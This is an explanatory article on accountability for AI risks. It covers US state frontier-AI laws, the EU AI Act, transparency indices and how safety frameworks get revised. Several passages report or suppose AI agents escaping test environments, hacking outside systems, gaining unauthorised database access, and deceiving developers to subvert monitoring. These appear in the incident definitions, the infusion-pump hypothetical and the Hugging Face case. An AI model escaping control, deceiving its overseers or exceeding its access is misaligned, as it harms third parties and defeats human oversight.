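# Accountability for AI risks: disclosure, independent evaluation and penalties for developers and deployers

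## The three parts of accountability and the companies they bind

Accountability for AI risks means that companies that build or use artificial intelligence must answer to outsiders for the dangers they create. It has three parts: companies disclose how their AI models behave, outsiders check those disclosures, and companies that put other people at undue risk face penalties. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted versions of this scheme for developers of frontier models. A developer is a company that trains a model, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models.

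The idea comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them an organisation merely hands over information on its own terms. Transparency alone is also not enough for accountability, because a company can publish a document that no particular body has to scrutinise.

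The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, applied much the same scheme to AI in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). The report describes a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation informs consequences such as regulation and legal liability.

### From the model to the patient

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model. A medical software company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on clinical text) and builds a product that summarizes doctors' notes. A hospital buys the product. A summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and a doctor who has read only the summary prescribes penicillin.

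The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found. It can retrain the model, add safeguards and document weaknesses, but it cannot foresee every clinic that will rely on the model. The medical software company knows the clinical purpose. It can test summaries against real notes, build in human review and monitor errors, but it cannot easily find flaws inherited from the base model. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, makes this last point in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, which uses a similar product as its example. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use. It sees how hurried doctors use the summaries, and it can require them to open the original record or stop using the product, but it cannot retrain the model. The patient knows about the allergy but may not know that the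 prescription relied on a software summary of the note.

No single party has enough knowledge and control to reliably prevent the error. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) concludes that developers and deployers should both be accountable, and that information about intended uses should pass down the value chain while information about actual effects passes back up.

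Putting the whole duty on the medical software company, which understands the use best, could still go wrong. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show how. In its simplest version, a developer brings a product to safety level $\beta_0$, and a specialist firm raises it to $\beta_1$. The firms share revenue, which grows with the final safety level, and each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. With round numbers and an even split, the developer earns $2\beta_1-\beta_0^2$ and the specialist earns $2\beta_1-(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$. Each firm adds one unit of safety, because any more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue, and the product ends up at level 2.

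If a regulator orders only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless and can still make a small profit. The developer's earnings rise from 3 to 3.6, the specialist's fall from 3 to 0.36, and the product is less safe than it was with no rule. If the regulator also requires one unit from the developer, safety returns to 2.

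The effect depends on the floor being weak, at or below the level the firms would have reached without regulation. Laufer and colleagues find the effect across a wide range of settings in their full model, where the firms first bargain over how to split the revenue. In some settings, they also find that well-chosen floors on both firms make the product safer and both firms richer. These results are theoretical and don't measure the effects of any existing law, but they give lawmakers a reason to consider how the developer will respond before writing a rule for the software company.

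### Why a company may take too little care

Another round of testing might cost the developer $1 million and prevent $5 million worth of injuries to patients. If those injuries would cost the developer only $200,000 in lost sales, skipping the tests is more profitable, even though they would prevent more harm than they cost. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Lawsuits and damaged reputations shift some of that cost back onto the company, but the amount varies.

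A hospital usually cannot tell which model is safer, because the developer has seen its own test results and the hospital has not. This is called information asymmetry. As a result, a developer that tested thoroughly may get no better price than one that did not. If hospitals could recognise the safer model, they might pay extra for it, which would shrink the problem.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index to show how little outsiders could see. The index scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed, and they averaged 31 per cent for how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for the effects of their models once in use. The second figure may reflect ignorance as well as secrecy, because developers do not always know where their models end up, especially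 when anyone can download them. Forcing developers to publish everything they know would still leave gaps that only deployers and independent researchers can fill.

### Harm done and risk created

A patient who reacts to penicillin can sue for the harm. This kind of accountability requires an injury, a cause that the patient can prove and a defendant able to pay. A developer that promised to test for some danger and released its model without doing so has created a risk even if nobody ever gets hurt, and a regulator can fine it, as police can fine a drunk driver who reached home safely. The NTIA report describes this second kind when it refers to holding companies accountable for "imposing unacceptable risks or making unfounded claims", since neither requires a victim.

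Answering for harm may be enough for an ordinary prescribing error, but it works badly where the harm could be enormous, because compensation comes after the damage, which may exceed everything the company owns. Bommasani and colleagues draw a lesson about timing from the early internet. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the security weaknesses the program had exploited remained.

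Penalties for risk are difficult to apply because someone must decide which risks are unacceptable before the harm appears, on evidence that may be limited. A regulator that wrongly judges a risk unacceptable burdens useful products without preventing harm.

### Why the parts need one another

If the developer publicly claims that its model handles medical text well, but no outsider has tested the claim, the hospital may relax its own checks because of it. The patient is then worse off than if the developer had said nothing.

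The California report's main example of unverified assurance is the tobacco industry. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed the danger. In 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. After the companies lobbied against anything stronger, the first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on each packet, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". This formally disclosed a risk, but the companies kept what they knew about its size in their files until lawsuits forced them to release it. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

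Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and that an industry's claims need independent validation. They explicitly do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have published safety frameworks describing how they will identify and reduce severe risks. They also call the tobacco case "particularly egregious", so it shows how badly unverified disclosure can fail but is little evidence of how often it does. The case also supports a role for the courts, because although penalties depend on facts, it was the threat of penalties that, after four decades, brought the facts out.

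Checking alone may not lead to a remedy. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste but usually cannot enforce a remedy, so they depend on a parliament to apply pressure. An evaluator who discovers that the model drops allergies from summaries likewise depends on the hospital to cancel its contract or a regulator to step in. A regulator that can fine companies but cannot find out whether the base model or the fine-tuning caused the omission will sometimes punish the wrong firm, and if careful and careless companies are fined alike, the fines give neither a reason to be careful.

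The California report calls its approach "trust but verify". Developers understand their models better than anyone else, so policy relies on their expertise and has them publish what they do. Independent evaluators then test the developers' claims, with legal protection for the evaluators and for employees who report wrongdoing. In 2025, the report predicted that good companies would gain from this, because a verified safety record should reduce their exposure to lawsuits and draw competitors into a "race to the top".

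### From a veto to three state laws

The report grew out of SB 1047, a bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed on 29 September 2024. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the bill would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harms. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. It would not have covered a hospital tool built on a small model. But Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to study what the state should do.

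Their group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. By then the evidence had changed. OpenAI had written in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in May Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the report. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety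 Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that safety and liability provisions were dropped under lobbying from the technology industry. SB 53 still selects models by training compute, so part of Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to it, but it imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047 would have.

New York came next with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Act as very similar to the other two laws, except that it requires third-party audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In September 2026 California added a framework for independent verification organisations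 and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40 per cent. In the hospital's supply chain, though, the laws bind only the developer of the base model. The medical software company and the hospital are accountable under other rules, if at all. The European Union's AI Act covers more of the chain, with separate requirements for developers of general-purpose models and for companies that build applications on them.

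People who accept that AI companies should be accountable disagree about where to start. One camp would rely on existing liability law, because courts already apply it to new technologies and it penalises only harm that someone can prove. Another would begin with transparency. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour yet, so disclosure should come first and supply the information for later rules. A third camp wants verification now. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California holds companies to their own commitments with no systematic way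 to check whether they keep them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Requiring disclosure first makes sense if the evidence arrives before serious harm does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a follow-up to the California report, still defends SB 53 as a critical first step, but it records that within a year of the law's passage models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. That is harder than passing a disclosure law because it requires skilled evaluators with access to the models, and Illinois has given itself until 2028 to start its audits.

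## What developers must disclose

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 came first and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. The amendment and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Under each law, developers publish some information, send some to a state office in confidence and keep the rest.

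### Which companies the laws bind

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 5 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

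A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds.

New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

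Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to disclose its dangers. The penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not risk a fine under it.

Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models. California's legislators also worried about too narrow a definition, and wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every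 year, but it cannot change them itself.

### What developers publish

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must cover. They include:

- how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
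- how it manages risks from models that it uses internally.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

All three laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model that leaves allergies out of medical summaries does not meet this definition, no matter how many patients it harms.

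Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Besides the basic facts, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their frameworks. Illinois asks for these summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can check claims more easily. All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse those made reasonably and in good faith.

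### What goes to the state in confidence

Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, such as a model circumventing the company's oversight. They must send summaries of these assessments to a state office every three months. In California, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the office has to agree to the change.

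New York and Illinois also require a filing that resembles a company registration. A large developer must name its contacts and main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. For a private company, the main owners are those with a stake of 5 per cent or more. Illinois requires a new filing every year and New York every two years. The filings contain little about safety, but they give officials a contact at each developer.

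### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and all three define them as any of these events:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
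4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Suppose a developer is testing a software agent built on a frontier model. The agent breaks out of its test environment, enters a hospital's network and changes the settings on an infusion pump. One patient receives an overdose and survives. The developer must report the incident, because it lost control of the model and the patient suffered an injury.

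Now suppose the agent enters the same network but leaves the pumps alone and copies two million patient records. The hospital spends $40 million dealing with the theft. The developer has no duty to report this, because nobody suffers a physical injury, the loss is far below $1 billion, and the agent has not deceived its developer. The developer's failure to contain the agent was the same in both cases, but the duty to report depends on what the agent did after it escaped.

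Something close to the second case happened in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, which California said did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) shows that legislators had narrowed this part of the bill late in the process, limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

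### One report, from discovery to the public

Suppose that on the morning of 1 March 2027, the developer in the infusion-pump case discovers what happened. If the agent can still reach the pumps, patients are in imminent danger, and the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Whether or not the danger continues, the developer must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by the morning of 4 March. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for a full investigation. California allows 15 days from discovery, until 16 March.

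The developer files the California report with the Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report includes the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too, so the hospital could file one. The office must review the developer's report but can choose whether to review the hospital's. SB 53 gives the office no express power to inspect the developer's systems or order a repair. The office or the attorney general may pass the report to the governor, legislators or other agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

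The public never sees the report, because SB 53 exempts it from California's public records law. The office produces an annual summary for the Legislature and the governor, with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due from 1 January 2027, so the pump case could not appear until the second, in 2028. Even then, the injured patient may not learn from the summary which company lost control of its model.

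Officials in other states may know little more. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York could do this fairly easily because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services and has the power to share reports with other governments.

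### Who can blow the whistle

If a developer fails to file a report, its employees may be the only people who know. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the problem. If the employee sues and shows that reporting the problem contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

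Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a sales engineer who comes across alarming test results does not. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the late amendments removed protection for contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

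The sales engineer can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, so "illusion" is too strong a word in that case. The gap is wider for lawful dangers, which could easily include serious ones because SB 53 prohibits so little. The whistleblower rules are broader than the company's own reporting duty in one respect, because they cover catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

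Illinois copied California's protection for covered employees and amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
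|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Public, on the developer's website | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
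| Transparency report | Public, by the model's release | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief |
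| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| First annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Whistleblower protection | Covered employees | None in the Act | Covered employees, and any employee who reports a violation |

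### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers more developers. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Most must also keep technical documentation on training and testing, which the European Commission's AI Office can request. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that developers of these models must also meet cybersecurity and reporting requirements.

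A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to meet these obligations. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself, which may tell the public more than the European summaries do. But it does not require them to send officials a fuller version, so the AI Office can learn more than California's regulators.

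The EU's incident rule is also broader. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These can include a single death, serious harm to someone's health or property, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of two million patient records would probably count, though these American state laws would not require developers to report it. The Code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

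More broadly worded reporting rules have not guaranteed that companies report incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute tentatively attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the Act covers. It recommends interpreting the rule in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

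### Where disclosure breaks down

SB 53 tells large developers which topics to address but sets no minimum level of safety. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that gives novices significant help in making a pathogen, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release such a model, the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a fine, while the second can argue that it considered some safeguards. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also weaken a framework later, as long as they publish and justify the change. New York's "in detail" requirement may make vague promises riskier, depending on how officials and courts read the phrase.

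Developers can also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy makes sense, because a precise account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary, and SB 53 appoints nobody to compare the redacted and full versions. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors will see the unredacted documents.

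Outsiders can see even less of models that a developer uses only internally. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for evaluation does not count. A developer could use a powerful new model in its own research for a year without telling the public that it exists. The developer's framework would have to explain how it manages the risks of internal use in general, but the findings from its assessments of this model would go only to the state. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

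In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the stolen patient records, and would apply even if no one had been injured.

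### The dispute over flexibility

Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment report defends SB 53's flexibility as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which rules written too early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by supplying evidence for better rules. The American Enterprise Institute also argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Companies could once quietly abandon a voluntary promise, but now they must keep it or publicly explain the change.

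CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation considers SB 53 too weak without systematic checks on compliance, and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The case for flexibility depends on evidence reaching the government. The Hugging Face hack poses a problem for that case, because the most relevant evidence of the summer came from a voluntary announcement. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must ensure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. The state could do that without dictating the contents of safety frameworks, by requiring reports of escapes and intrusions even if they injure nobody. New York may not need a new law to require more disclosure. From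 January, its AI office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, which lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks.

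## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

A disclosure law can make companies publish more without making them act more safely. Publishing test results makes a developer's models safer only if it changes what the developer or its customers do. For example, the developer might fix a weakness before publishing the results, or a hospital might switch to a competitor with better ones. Researchers have mostly measured what AI companies publish, because most of what the companies do is not public. Better evidence of how disclosure affects conduct comes from older rules for restaurants, factories and companies that lose customers' data.

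### How much AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its training data sources or names the outsiders who tested its model before release. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

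The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this drop, but the three figures are not strictly comparable. In 2023 the researchers used what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and had to search for information on six of the companies on their own.

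Some of the decline still reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though the new indicators may explain part of that drop.

The 2024 results suggest that companies will disclose more when someone asks them to, but won't necessarily keep doing so. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. This falls short of the "race to the top" that Bommasani and colleagues predicted, although their prediction assumed that outsiders would verify what companies published.

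The index cannot show whether a model is safe, because a developer can earn the point for publishing its risk test results whether they are reassuring or alarming.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is meant to assess safety practices as well as openness. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a voluntary company survey. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas.

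| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

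All nine companies did better on sharing information than on existential safety, which concerns whether people could keep control of much more capable AI. Since the winter edition, one company's overall grade has risen and four have fallen. The grades are expert opinions based mainly on documents, so a company that does good work without publicising it may get a poor grade. The reviewers also criticised companies for things that SB 53 does not cover, such as military contracts. A company's grade can change slightly without any change in how it tests its models.

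### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The promises included having outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting on their models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

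Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. A company may have excellent security and sensible reasons not to describe it, and some of the 16 hardly develop models at all. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining what they did about each one.

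It is easier to check whether a company has published a document it promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The frameworks that companies did publish commit them to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

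Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores are not surprising. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best practices from across the 12 frameworks would score 54 per cent, so most companies could promise much more just by adopting what others already do. These scores cover only written commitments, and a developer may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

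### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of SB 53 is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines how openly developers revise their frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn about it.

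Eight of the revisions came with some explanation that could be scored in this way. They contained 392 material changes, and readers could not have identified 64 per cent of them from the explanations. If changes mentioned only in general terms are counted as identifiable, the figure falls to 30 per cent. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research and development compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version uses "historical rates" as the baseline and gives no number, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

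SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes, but Zhu found that the share of changes that were unannounced was slightly higher after the law took effect, at 67 per cent in the five revisions after that date compared with 60 per cent in the three before. Only two developers had scored revisions both before and after the law applied, and their results moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's share rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent. With so few revisions and no comparison group, the study does not show what effect the law had.

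Zhu also found that, leaving aside new commitments, 75 per cent of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers did not announce 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not conclude that companies hid the weaker commitments on purpose, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what is new.

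Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding and the later checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Announced changes were hard to distinguish consistently from partly announced ones, although the main results changed little when different models did the coding. A weaker promise is also only indirect evidence of weaker safety, because a company can drop a promise and continue the practice.

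Transparency reports will be easier to compare once there is another edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 2025 edition appeared the month before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline if the new edition uses the same indicators.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment

The largest revision in Zhu's data is version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards the company did not yet have. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

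Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the reasons two people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's tests had shown that a model crossed a threshold, the company might have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

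Kaplan's objection would not apply to a rule that bound every developer, but Karnofsky's would. Any rule that attaches a burdensome consequence to a test result gives the company a reason to prefer a particular result. Karnofsky's objection is therefore an argument for having someone else run the test, or at least check it.

Anthropic announced that it had loosened its unilateral commitments and explained why at length. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision, and the announcement gave no hint of 27 of them, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

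SB 53 could not have kept Anthropic's pause commitment in place, because the law would have let the company remove it later. The commitment was also not in the Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic says it endorsed SB 53 because developers should be open about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, calls the framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that the framework's risk tiers trigger no binding safeguards.

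The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

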